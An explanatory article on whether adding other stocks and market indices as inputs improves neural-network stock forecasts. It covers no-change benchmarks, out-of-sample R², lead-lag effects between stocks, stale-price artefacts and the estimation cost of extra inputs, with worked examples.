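# One series or many: using other stocks and market indices as inputs to neural stock-price forecasts

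## What is being forecast and what counts as an extra series

Forecasting stock prices with neural networks means trying to predict a share's next price, or its next change in price, by fitting a flexible mathematical function to past market data. The simplest version, a univariate forecast, uses only the share's own past prices. A multivariate forecast also uses past values of other variables. Any input other than the share's own price history counts as an auxiliary series, such as a competitor's share price, a market index like the S&P 500, or an interest rate.

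Adding other stocks and market indices may help a forecast because companies share customers, suppliers and investors, so news about one is often news about another. But every added input gives the network more to fit, and daily share prices contain very little that anyone can predict. Published comparisons differ on whether the extra series improve forecasts. Much of the difference comes from how researchers scored their forecasts and what they meant by "multivariate".

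### Prices and returns

A price is a level, such as 2,400 rupees. A return is the percentage change in price over a period, usually one day. Some papers instead use the change in the logarithm of the price, which is almost the same for daily moves. Today's price is an excellent forecast of tomorrow's price but almost no help in forecasting tomorrow's return.

The table uses closing prices of Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate, from the last days of 2021, as printed in *Univariate and Multivariate LSTM Model for Short-Term Stock Market Prediction* (Kuber, Yadav and Yadav, 2022). The "forecast" copies the previous close. The close on 24 December was 2,372.80.

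| Date | Close (rupees) | Copied forecast | Error, % of close | Actual return | Forecast return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 Dec | 2,370.25 | 2,372.80 | 0.11 | −0.11% | 0 |
| 28 Dec | 2,398.40 | 2,370.25 | 1.17 | +1.19% | 0 |
| 29 Dec | 2,402.50 | 2,398.40 | 0.17 | +0.17% | 0 |
| 30 Dec | 2,359.10 | 2,402.50 | 1.84 | −1.81% | 0 |

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which is the average of the error column, is 0.82%. Someone could advertise this as 99% accuracy, even though the last column has no content.

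This is hard to see on a price chart. The copied forecast is the true curve moved one day to the right. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) explains that it looks good because the eye picks up the short horizontal gap between the two curves, while the error is the vertical gap.

The same thing happens over years of data. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, forecast the S&P 500 by copying its last close on each of 966 trading days up to July 2025. The MAPE was 0.817%, and the correlation between forecast and actual levels was 0.9973. The root mean squared error (RMSE, which weights large misses more heavily) was 53.16 index points. Their best LSTM, a type of network described below, did slightly worse, with an average RMSE of 54.06 points over 30 training runs, although its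 inputs included a volatility index, four economic series and three technical indicators. They did not run the same network without those inputs, so we can't tell whether the extras helped or hurt.

Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis (2019), in *High-performance stock index trading*, are candid about the problem. On the S&P 500 from 2010 to 2018 their LSTM had a MAPE of 0.66% and an "R²" of 99.94%, where the formula they give is that of a plain correlation between price levels. Copying had a MAPE of 0.64%, and the network got the direction of the next move right 51% of the time. (Their absolute errors seem to favour the network heavily, 11 points against 20. But dividing each by its percentage error implies an average index level near 1,700 in one case and 3,100 in the other, so the two probably refer to different versions of the index.)

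Sometimes a network learns to copy the current day's price. In *Reinforcement Learning for Stock Transactions* (2025), a network's next-day forecasts fell within 2% of the true close 75.52% of the time, but they were just the current day's price. Copying that price directly did so 76.56% of the time.

### Scoring a forecast against no change

The copying rule has a proper name, the no-change forecast: the next price equals the last one or, equivalently, the next return is zero. Papers also call it the naive, persistence or random-walk forecast. A random walk is a series in which each change is pure chance,

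$$P_{t+1} = P_t + \varepsilon_{t+1},$$

with $\varepsilon$ averaging zero. On such a series, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out, any method that beats the no-change forecast does so by luck. Stock prices come close to being one.

A network with thousands of adjustable weights can closely match its training data even if the data contain no real pattern, so a good fit may be luck. An out-of-sample test therefore uses only data that played no part in fitting or choosing the model. Sitaula and Opitz, for instance, fitted their models on data from 2006 to about September 2021 and tested them on later data.

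The usual score for returns is the out-of-sample R²:

$$R^2_{\text{OOS}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t - \hat r_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t - b_t)^2}$$

Here $r_t$ is the return on test day $t$, $\hat r_t$ is the model's forecast and $b_t$ is the forecast of a simple benchmark. When the benchmark is the no-change forecast, $b_t = 0$. A score of 1% means the model's squared error is 1% smaller than the benchmark's. A negative score means the model's error is larger, and the score has no lower limit.

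If a network forecasts a rise of 0.5% for each of the four days in the table, its MAPE on prices is 0.99%, against 0.82% for copying. That difference is too small to notice on a chart, but the network's R² is −33%. Four days are far too few for a real test, but the same contrast appears in longer ones. The best LSTM in Sitaula and Opitz has a correlation of 0.9972 on price levels and an R² of about −3%, calculated as one minus the squared ratio of the two RMSEs.

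*Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (Campbell and Thompson, 2008), which studies monthly and annual returns on the S&P 500, uses the average of all past returns as its benchmark instead of zero. For daily returns on a single stock, this choice makes a small difference, but not a negligible one. If a stock gains 0.05% a day on average, with a standard deviation of 2%, a constant forecast of 0.05% already scores about 0.06% against a benchmark of zero.

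*Cross-Bond Panel Learning for Next-Day Price Forecasting of Chinese Convertible Bonds* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes the same score in terms of price changes for convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares. Networks trained to forecast the price change scored −0.35%, while networks of the same kind trained to forecast the price itself scored −10.4%, because they first had to reproduce the last close and did so imperfectly.

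### Why daily returns leave so little to explain

Split tomorrow's return into the part that someone could predict from everything known today and the part that is a surprise. The highest R² any model can reach is the variance of the first part divided by the variance of the whole:

$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r_{t+1} \mid \mathcal F_t]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(r_{t+1})}$$

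where $\mathcal F_t$ stands for the information available on day $t$. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, set out this ceiling and put reported out-of-sample values for daily stock returns at typically below 1%.

The surprise is large because prices respond to news, which nobody knows in advance. The predictable part is small because people trade on it. Anyone who can tell that a share will rise tomorrow buys it today, which raises today's price.

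An R² of 1% for daily returns means a correlation of 0.1 between forecast and return. A trader who sizes each day's bet in proportion to such a forecast earns, before costs, an average daily profit of about a tenth of its standard deviation. Over a year of 252 trading days, the ratio of average profit to standard deviation grows to about 1.6 (0.1 × √252), which is already very good for bets on one stock. An R² of 10% would give a ratio of about 5. If a large, heavily traded share had such a profitable pattern, traders would exploit it until it shrank.

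Measured values fit this picture. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, forecast daily US stock returns with CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees and was among their strongest benchmarks. Its out-of-sample R² ran from −0.25% to −0.03%, depending on how many past days it used. (Its forecasts still ranked stocks well enough to produce large trading profits before costs, so an R² near zero does not make a forecast worthless.)

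*Foreign Signal Radar* (2025) used signals from foreign markets to forecast the daily returns of S&P 500 stocks. In an average quarter, neural networks had a positive R² for 7.7% of the stocks, while the best of the four machine-learning methods had a positive R² for 35.8%. Ordinary regression did not have a positive R² for any stock. At least one of the four methods had a positive R² for 56.2% of stocks, but this figure counts a stock if any method did well on it, and some would do so by chance.

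Campbell and Thompson showed that even a very small R² can improve an investor's portfolio considerably. But if a paper reports an R² of 20% for daily returns, the model was probably scored on price levels or its inputs included future information.

### The networks

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes a window of past days in order and carries a set of numbers, the cell state $c_t$, from each day to the next:

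$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$$

The term $\tilde c_t$ is new content computed from the day's inputs and the network's previous output. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ hold values between 0 and 1 that set how much old content stays and how much new content enters. The symbol $\odot$ means that each number in the cell is scaled separately. A third gate controls what the cell passes on. In a univariate LSTM, each day's input is a single number, the stock's own price or return. Each auxiliary series adds one number to that input.

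A transformer compares the days in the window directly, without a running memory of this kind, and averages them using weights (the "attention") that depend on the data. A day from two months back can therefore influence the forecast as directly as yesterday. Attention can also be applied across series instead of across days.

A pretrained forecasting model is a network, now usually a transformer, that its developers have trained on a large collection of unrelated time series. Users then apply it to new series with little or no further training. Use with no further training is called zero-shot. *Chronos-2* (2025) describes one that alternates between attention over time within each series and attention across a group of related series. According to *Chronos-2* (2026), a later paper on the same model, changing the group labels is enough to switch it between univariate and multivariate forecasting.

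Models with general training have not reliably forecast daily returns. Rahimikia and colleagues tested the large version of Chronos, an earlier model in that family, in zero-shot use. Its R² was −46.86% with five past days of data and −1.37% with 512. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin made forecasts 20 trading days ahead for five large US stocks. Pretrained models usually beat networks trained from scratch on each stock, but only two of the ten model-stock pairs tested for significance reliably beat a forecast of zero return.

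### What papers call multivariate

"Multivariate" sometimes describes a model's outputs. Hewamalage and colleagues call any forecast of one series "univariate", even if it uses outside variables, and *Chronos-2* likewise distinguishes predicting several series jointly from predicting with covariates. In the stock literature, "multivariate" more often describes the inputs, and it covers several quite different kinds.

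The simplest extra series are the stock's own open, high, low and trading volume. Sitaula and Opitz found correlations above 0.99 among the open, high, low and close, so they kept only the close. Those correlations are between price levels, though, and the gap between the day's high and low shows how much the price swung during the day, which closing prices do not. Volume is not a price and may add information of its own.

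Technical indicators are formulas applied to the stock's own past prices, such as moving averages or the relative strength index, which weighs recent gains against recent losses. An indicator computed from closing prices adds no information beyond what a long enough run of those prices already contains. It can still help in practice. For example, a 50-day average gives a network with a five-day window some information about the 45 or so earlier days, but that information still comes from the same stock.

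When people ask whether one share can help to forecast another, most have other stocks and market indices in mind. Economic series, such as interest rates, unemployment and consumer sentiment, are another kind of extra input. Many of them are published monthly, so a daily model receives the same value for weeks. A "multivariate" result for one kind of input is weak evidence about the others.

Kuber and colleagues use "multivariate" for a model that takes no other stock or index as input. They trained one LSTM on closing prices alone and a multivariate one on closing prices plus ten technical indicators, using ten years of data for Reliance and for the software company Infosys. Each network handled one company. They concluded that the univariate version shows only the trend, while the multivariate one gives a clear picture of future prices.

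Their results do not support this. The error table covers only the multivariate network, whose MAPE was 26.67% for Reliance and 6.24% for Infosys, and they compared neither network with the no-change forecast. On the four December days in the table above, copying the last close had a MAPE of 0.82% for Reliance and 0.45% for Infosys. Four days is a small sample, but the network's MAPE was more than ten times as high for both stocks.

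The Reliance errors are also oddly uniform. The mean absolute error was 478 rupees and the RMSE was almost the same, at 484, so the network missed by nearly the same amount every day. The most likely explanation is that the share price had climbed above the range in the training data. Hewamalage and colleagues illustrate this failure in networks trained on raw levels.

Pooling, which is easy to confuse with using extra series, means training one network on many stocks while forecasting each stock from its own past. Pooling 100 stocks with 1,250 days each gives roughly 125,000 training examples instead of 1,250, but each example has no more inputs than before, so the forecast remains univariate.

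The extra examples can help. In *Forecast Accuracy Is Not Trading Profit* (2026), pooling lowered the squared error of small networks by less than 4% compared with training on each stock separately. It also raised the information coefficient, the correlation across stocks between forecast and realized returns, from around zero or below to above zero. Zhong and colleagues found that a pooled network had lower errors than separate ones for 79 of 90 bonds, but it still did not beat the no-change forecast. So a network trained on a whole market may beat one trained on a single share because it has more examples, even if one company's past does not help predict another's future.

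### A running example

Suppose a stock's daily returns have a standard deviation of 2% and its own past explains almost none of their variance. An analyst adds one series, such as a market index, whose true correlation with the next day's return is 0.05, so it explains 0.25% of the variance. The analyst has five years of data, or 1,250 trading days, to train a network. If the network learned the relation perfectly, its RMSE would fall from 2% to 1.9975%. On a 2,400-rupee share, that is a drop from 48 rupees to 47.94.

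## Whether another series moves first

Analysts often choose auxiliary series by their same-day correlation with the target, which is easy to compute and usually high. But forecasting requires a lead, meaning that one series' move today helps predict the other's move later. Two stocks can have a same-day correlation of 0.8 even when neither stock's move today helps predict the other's move tomorrow.

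Take two banks whose daily returns are

$$r_{A,t} = m_t + a_t, \qquad r_{B,t} = m_t + b_t$$

where $m_t$ is the effect of news about the whole sector and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the effects of news about each bank. Suppose that sector news accounts for 80% of each bank's variance and that all three terms are unrelated to each other and to anything that happened earlier. The same-day correlation is then 0.8. Anyone who somehow had tomorrow's return on bank A could explain 64% of the variance of bank B's. But today's return on A contains only today's news, which is already in B's price, so the correlation between A today and B tomorrow is zero.

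The opposite can happen too. Lo and MacKinlay (1989), in *When Are Contrarian Profits Due to Stock Market Overreaction?*, describe a hypothetical market in which stock number $i$ reacts to a common piece of news $i$ days late:

$$R_{i,t} = \mu_i + \beta_i \Lambda_{t-i} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is fresh news each day, $\mu_i$ is the stock's average return and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Stock 1 reacts to Monday's news on Tuesday, and stock 2 reacts to it on Wednesday. No stock's own past helps to forecast its return, so a univariate forecast would have no predictive power in this market. Stock 1's return today does help to forecast stock 2's return tomorrow. But their same-day returns are uncorrelated because they reflect different days' news, so an analyst who screened candidates by same-day correlation would discard the one series that helps.

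### How much a lead can add

Call the target's next-day return $y$, its own past returns $w$ and today's move in the auxiliary series $x$. Some of $x$ may already be in $w$, because the two series moved together today. Regress $x$ on $w$ and keep the leftover, $\tilde x$, which is uncorrelated with the target's own past. Adding $\tilde x$ to a linear forecast then leaves the contribution of $w$ unchanged and simply adds to it. The best coefficient on $\tilde x$ is $\operatorname{Cov}(y,\tilde x)/\operatorname{Var}(\tilde x)$, and the extra variance it explains, as a share of the total, is

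$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y,\tilde x)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde x)\,\operatorname{Var}(y)} = \operatorname{Corr}(y,\tilde x)^2$$

The running example's 0.25% is the square of its 0.05 correlation, so weaker leads add disproportionately less. A correlation of 0.02 adds only 0.04%, while one of 0.1 adds 1%.

Using the leftover instead of $x$ itself in the formula matters. Suppose a stock tends to reverse slightly, with a correlation of −0.1 between one day's return and the next, and a competitor has a same-day correlation of 0.8 with it. Even if the competitor has no lead, its return today will have a correlation of −0.08 with the stock's return tomorrow (0.8 × −0.1). An analyst who looked only at that number would expect a gain of 0.64%, but the true gain is zero because the stock's own return today already contains all the useful information in the competitor's return.

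The formula covers only linear relations. A network can also use nonlinear ones, such as a lead that appears only after large falls, which an ordinary correlation may miss. The gain is then the increase in the share of variance that the best possible forecast explains, and no single correlation gives it.

### When an index helps

Write the stock's next return as a market part and a part of its own:

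$$r_{t+1} = \beta m_{t+1} + e_{t+1}$$

The index's past can improve the forecast only by helping to predict one of these two terms.

People who add an index usually have the market term in mind. Even if a stock follows the market closely, the market's move tomorrow is unknown today. If the index explains half of the stock's variance on the same day, the gain from this term is at most half of the R² obtained by predicting the index from its own past. To reach the 0.25% of the running example, the index's own next-day R² would have to be 0.5%, which requires a correlation of about 0.07 between one day's index return and the next. Some indices may show such a correlation in some periods, and anyone can check this from the index data alone.

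The other route is a true lead, where the stock reacts late to market news and catches up the next day. An index can also improve the forecast when its lagged correlation with the stock is zero. Suppose market moves persist in full, while stock-specific moves partly reverse, with a correlation of −0.1 from one day to the next, and the market accounts for 64% of the stock's variance. The stock's own past then explains only 0.13% of the variance in its next return, because most of its past movement came from the market and does not reverse. Adding the index lets a model subtract the market's part and isolate the stock-specific part, which raises the R² to 0.36%.

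The evidence that broad indices lead individual stocks is fairly weak. *Do Industries Lead the Stock Market?* found that several of 34 US industry portfolios, including retail, metals and petroleum, led the market by up to two months, while the market led only a few industries. The proposed explanation is that many investors follow the market index but are slow to notice what an industry's returns imply for the economy. If so, the S&P 500 is one of the least promising series to add, because so many investors already watch it.

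### Large stocks before small ones

In the best-known case, the returns of large companies lead those of small ones. Lo and MacKinlay took the 551 stocks on the two main New York exchanges that had no missing weekly returns from July 1962 to December 1987 and sorted them into five groups by size. The correlation between last week's return on the largest stocks and this week's return on the smallest was 27.6%. The correlation between last week's return on the smallest stocks and this week's return on the largest was 2.0%.

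They were trying to explain why an index that gave every stock equal weight was so much more predictable than the individual stocks in it. The index had a correlation of about 30% between one week's return and the next, so last week's return explained about 9% of the variance of this week's. Across 4,786 individual stocks, the same correlation averaged −3.4%.

The answer is in the arithmetic of an average. The covariance of an equal-weighted index with its own past is

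$$\operatorname{Cov}(R_{m,t-1}, R_{m,t}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \sum_j \operatorname{Cov}(R_{i,t-1}, R_{j,t})$$

With 551 stocks, 551 terms pair a stock's past with its own present, and 303,050 pair one stock's past with another's present. If the own-stock terms are mostly negative and the total is positive, the cross-stock terms must be positive on balance. This is among the clearest cases in the literature for multivariate forecasts, because the information was in other stocks' pasts rather than the stock's own.

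Still, a correlation of 27.6% corresponds to 7.6% of the variance, and that overstates what an analyst would have gained, because the correlation does not account for what small stocks' own past already predicts. If the small-stock group had a correlation of 0.4 with its own previous week and a same-week correlation of 0.7 with the large group, a lagged correlation of 0.28 would appear even if large stocks added nothing beyond the small group's own past. The 0.4 is plausible, since Lo and MacKinlay put the figure for the smallest fifth of stocks as high as 49% in one part of their data. The asymmetry would appear as well, because large stocks' returns were less persistent. So the two correlations do not prove that large stocks help predict small ones beyond what the small stocks' own past predicts.

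This objection is much weaker, though, for someone forecasting a single small stock. The average stock's own past was nearly useless, and the past of the small-stock group is itself an auxiliary series, so the dispute is only about which series to add.

A single stock is also much noisier than a group of about 110. If the group's movements made up 20% of one small stock's weekly variance, the correlation would fall from 27.6% to about 12%, and the R² from 7.6% to 1.5%. Those figures would still be high by today's standards, but they come from weekly returns in a period that ended in 1987, and patterns often weaken after they are published.

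### Links between businesses

Something other than size may partly explain why big firms' stock returns lead those of small firms. Hou (2007), in *Industry Information Diffusion and the Lead-lag Effect in Stock Returns*, found that this lead occurs mostly within industries. Hou attributes it to industry news, especially bad news, reaching small firms' prices slowly. The lead was stronger in small, less competitive and neglected industries, and it was related to the continued drift in small firms' prices after big firms in the same industry report earnings.

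This narrows an analyst's search a good deal. A forecast for a small chemicals company probably needs the returns of large chemicals companies, which a broad index would dilute with those of banks and retailers. The finding about bad news also suggests using a model in which falls and rises in the leader can have different effects. A neural network can learn that difference on its own, but a plain correlation can't capture it.

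Some leads within or between industries come from pricing mistakes rather than useful news. *When the Tail Wags the Dog* points out that the large firms that lead an industry often have side businesses in other industries, while most small firms operate in only one. Suppose a large industrial company's shares rise because of its small medical division. Investors who don't separate the medical business from the industrial one may bid up small industrial firms that have no medical business. The paper reports same-period and lagged relations in returns that fit this explanation. Such a lead can improve a short-term forecast, but the gain could reverse when investors notice the mistake.

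Supply chains can also cause one stock to move before another. If demand for a manufacturer's products falls, its suppliers will eventually sell less, but investors in the suppliers may take time to react. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Stock Predictability via LLM-Augmented Semantic Networks*, trace this finding to work by Cohen and Frazzini in 2008. The analyst can identify the customer before looking at any returns, so it is clear in advance which stock should move first. This is an advantage over searching a whole market for correlations.

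Older studies tended to mix two kinds of links between stocks. Yan and Yu (2023), as summarized by Huang and colleagues, divide cross-stock predictability into a symmetric part, in which each stock's past predicts the other equally well, and a one-directional part. Lo and MacKinlay's correlations can be divided the same way. The symmetric part is the average of 27.6 and 2.0, or 14.8, and each direction differs from it by 12.8. A shared factor whose moves persist produces symmetric links, so an index or an industry average may then work as well as any individual stock. The choice of stock matters when the link is one-directional, as when a liquid stock leads an illiquid one.

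The two parts also seem to have different causes. In Huang and colleagues' account of a 2025 study by Li and Yan, symmetric links often end in long-term reversals, as if investors had overreacted, while one-directional links reflect news that investors were slow to use. This supports the slow-news explanation for one-directional links but weakens it for symmetric ones.

Huang and colleagues also tried to improve how companies are linked. They connected S&P 500 companies whose annual reports used similar language. Two unrelated firms may both write at length about supply-chain disruption, so the researchers had a large language model classify each connection. They then removed competitors and gave less weight to firms with substitute products. In a test on daily data from 2011 to 2019, the filtering raised the annualized Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its standard deviation) from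 0.742 to 0.820.

The difference between the two versions is modest. With nine years of returns, each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.33, though the difference is less uncertain because the two versions share many trades. The strategy also bets that linked stocks whose prices have drifted apart will converge again. This uses information from other stocks, but it does not show that one of them moves first.

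Rapach, Strauss and Zhou (2013) reported that the US market leads other national markets in monthly returns. A difference of a few hours in closing times matters little in monthly data, but in daily data it can create a lead by itself.

### Leads that last minutes

The strongest recent evidence comes from much shorter intervals. In *Sparse Signals in the Cross-Section of Returns*, Chinco, Clark-Joseph and Ye (2017) forecast the next minute's return for 250 randomly chosen New York Stock Exchange stocks on each trading day from 2005 to 2012. Their roughly 6,000 candidate inputs were the last three one-minute returns of every listed stock. For each forecast, they refitted the model on the previous 30 minutes of data.

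Ordinary regression can't estimate 6,000 coefficients from 30 observations, so the study used the LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes every coefficient and sets the weak ones to exactly zero. On average, it kept the returns of 12.7 other stocks. Less than 5% of these inputs stayed in the model for more than 15 minutes in a row. On 6 October 2010, for example, the returns of the discount retailer Family Dollar helped to predict those of a fifth of oil and gas stocks for about 50 minutes. An analyst would be unlikely to guess this link, but the chosen stocks tended to be ones with fresh news about their business.

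The table shows how much of the variation in one-minute returns the different forecasts explained.

| Inputs | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Stock's own last three returns | 7.365% |
| Market's last three returns | 0.311% |
| Own and market returns together | 5.553% |
| Own-return forecast plus LASSO forecast | 8.550% |

Adding other stocks to the stock's own past improved the forecast by 1.185 percentage points, while adding the market made it worse. The combined regression had more coefficients to estimate from the same 30 minutes of data, and the market apparently did not contain enough information to make up for this.

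Chinco and colleagues calculated these percentages by regressing each day's realized returns on the forecasts, with a new intercept and slope for each stock and day, so the percentages are not out-of-sample R² values as defined earlier. Forecasts ten times too large would score just as well under this method. The forecasts used only past data, so the added 1.185 points are evidence of a lead, but the reduction in squared error available to a trader may be smaller. The trading result, a Sharpe ratio of 1.8 after trading costs, is some reassurance.

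*Cross-Impact of Order Flow Imbalance in Equity Markets* (2021) looks at orders instead of returns. Order flow imbalance measures whether buying or selling pressure is stronger in a stock's list of waiting orders. In data on 100 large US stocks from 2017 to 2019, imbalances in other stocks did not help explain a stock's price move in the same minute once the model included the stock's own orders at several price levels. But past imbalances in other stocks did improve forecasts of the stock's later returns.

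The forecasting comparison is uneven because the model with only a stock's own flow used ordinary regression, while the model that added other stocks used the LASSO, which shrinks the coefficients. Shrinkage would probably have improved the smaller model too, so it may account for some of the apparent benefit of adding other stocks. In any case, the larger model's advantage faded within minutes.

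*When is cross impact relevant?* (2023) describes a likely mechanism, using five years of trade-by-trade data on 500 US-listed assets. Prices form first in the most heavily traded assets. Trades there then move the prices of related assets that trade less, at a speed that depends on how often those assets trade. This resembles the old lead of large stocks over small ones but is much faster.

In Chinese data, such leads fade as the interval grows. Fang, Wu and Tong (2025), in *From Data Acquisition to Lag Modeling*, studied 1,283 Chinese shares from 2019 to 2024. They first used daily data to find pairs that moved together, then searched for leads at one, five and fifteen minutes. In their strongest pair, one stock led the other by two minutes with a correlation of 0.32, which explains 10.5% of the variance. At fifteen minutes only the strongest relations remained significant, and in daily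 data most had disappeared. The 10.5% is the top result of a large search and was measured in-sample, so it is a poor guide to a typical pair.

It is easy to see why a lead of a few minutes disappears in daily data. Suppose a stock absorbs a fraction $f$ of each day's market news only on the next day, and would have a same-day correlation of $\rho$ with the market if it absorbed everything at once. The correlation between the market today and the stock tomorrow is then

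$$\operatorname{Corr}(m_t, r_{t+1}) = f\rho$$

A US trading session lasts 390 minutes. If the stock's closing price reflects none of the market news from the last five minutes, and news arrives evenly through the session, $f$ is about 1.3%. With $\rho = 0.5$, the lagged correlation is 0.0064 and the gain in R² is roughly 0.004%, about a sixtieth of the gain in the running example. To produce the running example's correlation of 0.05, a tenth of each day's market news, or about 39 minutes' worth, would have to go unreflected in the stock's price until the next day, which is hard to believe for a large, heavily traded share.

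Daily order data are consistent with this. Lu, Reinert and Cucuringu (2022), in *Trade Co-occurrence, Trade Flow Decomposition, and Conditional Order Imbalance in Equity Markets*, examined 457 US stocks from 2017 to 2019. The balance between buyer-initiated and seller-initiated trades was strongly related to a stock's return on the same day, but was significantly related to the next day's return for only a small share of stocks.

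Sorting trades by whether another stock had traded within 500 microseconds did reveal relations with later returns, weakly positive for imbalances in trades that stood alone and negative for imbalances in trades that coincided with other stocks' trades. Portfolios built on these signals had Sharpe ratios of up to 2.38, while the imbalance of all trades together gave a negative ratio. Activity in other stocks may therefore still help at a daily horizon, but here it helped by showing which of the stock's own trades to count, and it required data far more detailed than closing prices.

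### Leads that come from the clock

Closing prices can make the market appear to lead a share even when investors reacted instantly. The recorded close is usually the price of the last trade, which for a thinly traded share may have happened well before the market closed. If the last trade was 39 minutes before the end of the session, market news from those minutes will be missing from the share's recorded return today and will appear in tomorrow's. The formula above then gives the same lagged correlation of 0.05 as in the running example, although no investor reacted slowly.

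The forecast would be correct, in that the recorded return would tend to follow the index, but nobody could earn that return. It starts from a price at which the share no longer trades, and the first seller next morning will ask for a price that includes the news.

Stale prices also affect the index. An average of many shares that last traded at different times takes a day or more to reflect all the news, so its returns seem to persist. The equal-weighted index in Lo and MacKinlay had a correlation of 35.5% from one day to the next, and some of that must be stale pricing, since the index gives the smallest companies the same weight as the largest. They argue from separate calculations that missed trades cannot account for all the cross-effects in their weekly data. That seems right for weekly returns, where an hour's delay is a small part of the interval, but it is less reassuring for daily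 closes of small companies.

Markets in different time zones produce a similar effect on a larger scale. The whole New York session takes place between the close of India's National Stock Exchange at 15:30 local time and its next opening at 9:15. Monday's S&P 500 return is known before Indian trading starts on Tuesday, and it will help to forecast Reliance's return from Monday's close to Tuesday's close. Unlike a stale price, this is legitimate information, but much of the reaction will already be in Tuesday's opening price. An analyst who wants to trade should forecast the return from the open instead, and will usually find that the S&P 500 helps much less. Matching the two markets by calendar date is a worse mistake if the analyst uses Monday's S&P 500 return to forecast Monday's return in India, because New York opens after India has closed.

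### Testing for a lead before training a network

An ordinary regression on daily data takes a few seconds and can rule out many candidate series before anyone trains a network. The following order of steps works for one target and one auxiliary series.

1. Write down the mechanism and the expected direction, such as "large customer leads supplier". If the series came out of a search through many candidates, the usual significance thresholds are far too lenient.

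2. Convert both series to returns and record when each value became available. Start the target's return from a price at which someone could have traded after that time. For a foreign market, this usually means the next open.

3. Compute the correlation at several lags in both directions, for example from five days before to five days after. A tall bar at lag zero is only same-day correlation. A lead should appear where the auxiliary series comes first.

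4. Regress the target's return on its own recent returns, then add the recent returns of the auxiliary series and test whether their coefficients are jointly zero. This is a Granger test, which Fang and colleagues also used. It removes the echo of the target's own past that can make a raw lagged correlation misleading. Any market control must be lagged as well. One of Fang and colleagues' regressions includes the market's return from the same minute, which is fine for describing a relation but would not be available for a forecast.

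5. Repeat the test after removing days on which the target hardly traded, and again with a one-day gap between the auxiliary move and the start of the target's return. A lead that vanishes under the first change was probably a stale price. If it vanishes only with the gap, it may be real but short.

6. Let rises and falls in the auxiliary series have separate coefficients. Given Hou's finding on bad news, this is the first departure from a straight line worth trying.

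7. Run the regression separately on the first and second halves of the training period, and check that the sign and rough size agree. Leave the final test period alone.

A test that finds no lead is weak evidence that none exists. With 1,250 trading days (five years) of data, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.028 (1/√1250), so the running example's true correlation of 0.05 is 1.8 standard errors from zero. A test at the usual 5% level would detect it about 42% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the analyst would need about 3,100 days, or more than twelve years, and the lead would have to stay the same throughout. With five years of data, the analyst therefore has to give a good reason to expect the lead nearly as much weight as the test result.

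## How extra series add noise

An auxiliary series can make a forecast worse even if it really does lead the target. The model has to estimate the relation between the two from past data, and any error in the estimate ends up in the forecast. The damage is larger if the analyst picked the series from a long list or if the relation changes after training.

### The cost of estimating more coefficients

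In the running example, a linear forecast with one input has a true coefficient of 0.05 when the input and the target's returns are both scaled to a variance of one. With 1,250 days of data, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.028, so it could easily come out at 0.02 or 0.08. On average, this error adds 0.028², or about 0.08% of the variance of the target's returns, to the forecast's squared error.

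Each further input adds about as much again. With $k$ inputs and $T$ days, the average increase in squared error is

$$\frac{k}{T-k-1}$$

as a share of the noise variance, meaning the variance that the inputs could not explain even if the analyst knew the true coefficients. The true gain has to cover this cost. In the table, all the inputs together explain 0.25% of the variance, however many there are.

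| Inputs | Estimation cost | Net gain, least squares | Net gain, best shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One series, one lag | 0.08% | +0.17% | +0.19% |
| One series, five lags | 0.40% | −0.15% | +0.10% |
| Ten series, one lag | 0.81% | −0.56% | +0.06% |
| Ten series, twenty lags | 19% | −19% | +0.004% |

An analyst who has found the right series can still make the forecast worse by including its last five daily returns when only yesterday's matters. Ten stocks at twenty lags make 200 inputs, which raise the RMSE from 2% to about 2.18%. Least squares would need about 4,000 days (16 years) of data for the benefit of ten inputs to offset the noise they add, and 80,000 days for 200. The fit to the training data keeps improving as inputs are added, because 200 useless ones will explain about 16% of its variance by chance.

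The formula is exact if the inputs follow a normal distribution, the noise has constant variance and is independent from day to day, and the relation stays the same after training. It leaves out the intercept, which adds about as much error as one more input. Real returns have extreme days and volatile periods, which usually increase the added error. Correlation among the inputs does not change the added error, so ten bank stocks add as much as ten unrelated stocks, although they contain much less separate information.

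The last column of the table shows what shrinkage can do. Cameron (2024), in *ML Part 2*, gives the simplest case, which multiplies an unbiased estimate by a factor $a$ between 0 and 1. If the true coefficient is $\theta$ and the estimate has variance $v$, the squared error of the shrunken estimate is

$$a^2 v + (1-a)^2\theta^2$$

The first term is noise, which shrinkage reduces, and the second is the bias it introduces. The best factor is $\theta^2/(\theta^2+v)$, or about 0.76 in the running example. Ridge regression does something similar for many inputs at once by adding a penalty on the sum of squared coefficients. If the inputs are uncorrelated and jointly explain a share $R^2$ of the variance, the best uniform shrinkage leaves a gain of roughly

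$$\frac{(R^2)^2}{R^2 + k/T}$$

This is never negative, but it becomes tiny with many inputs. It also assumes that the analyst knows how much to shrink, but in practice the analyst has to estimate that too.

Early stopping has a similar effect in networks. Training starts from small weights, and the analyst stops it when the error on separate validation data stops falling, so the weights have less time to grow. Shen and Xiu (2025) found in simulations that early stopping works much like a penalty on squared weights (*Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*).

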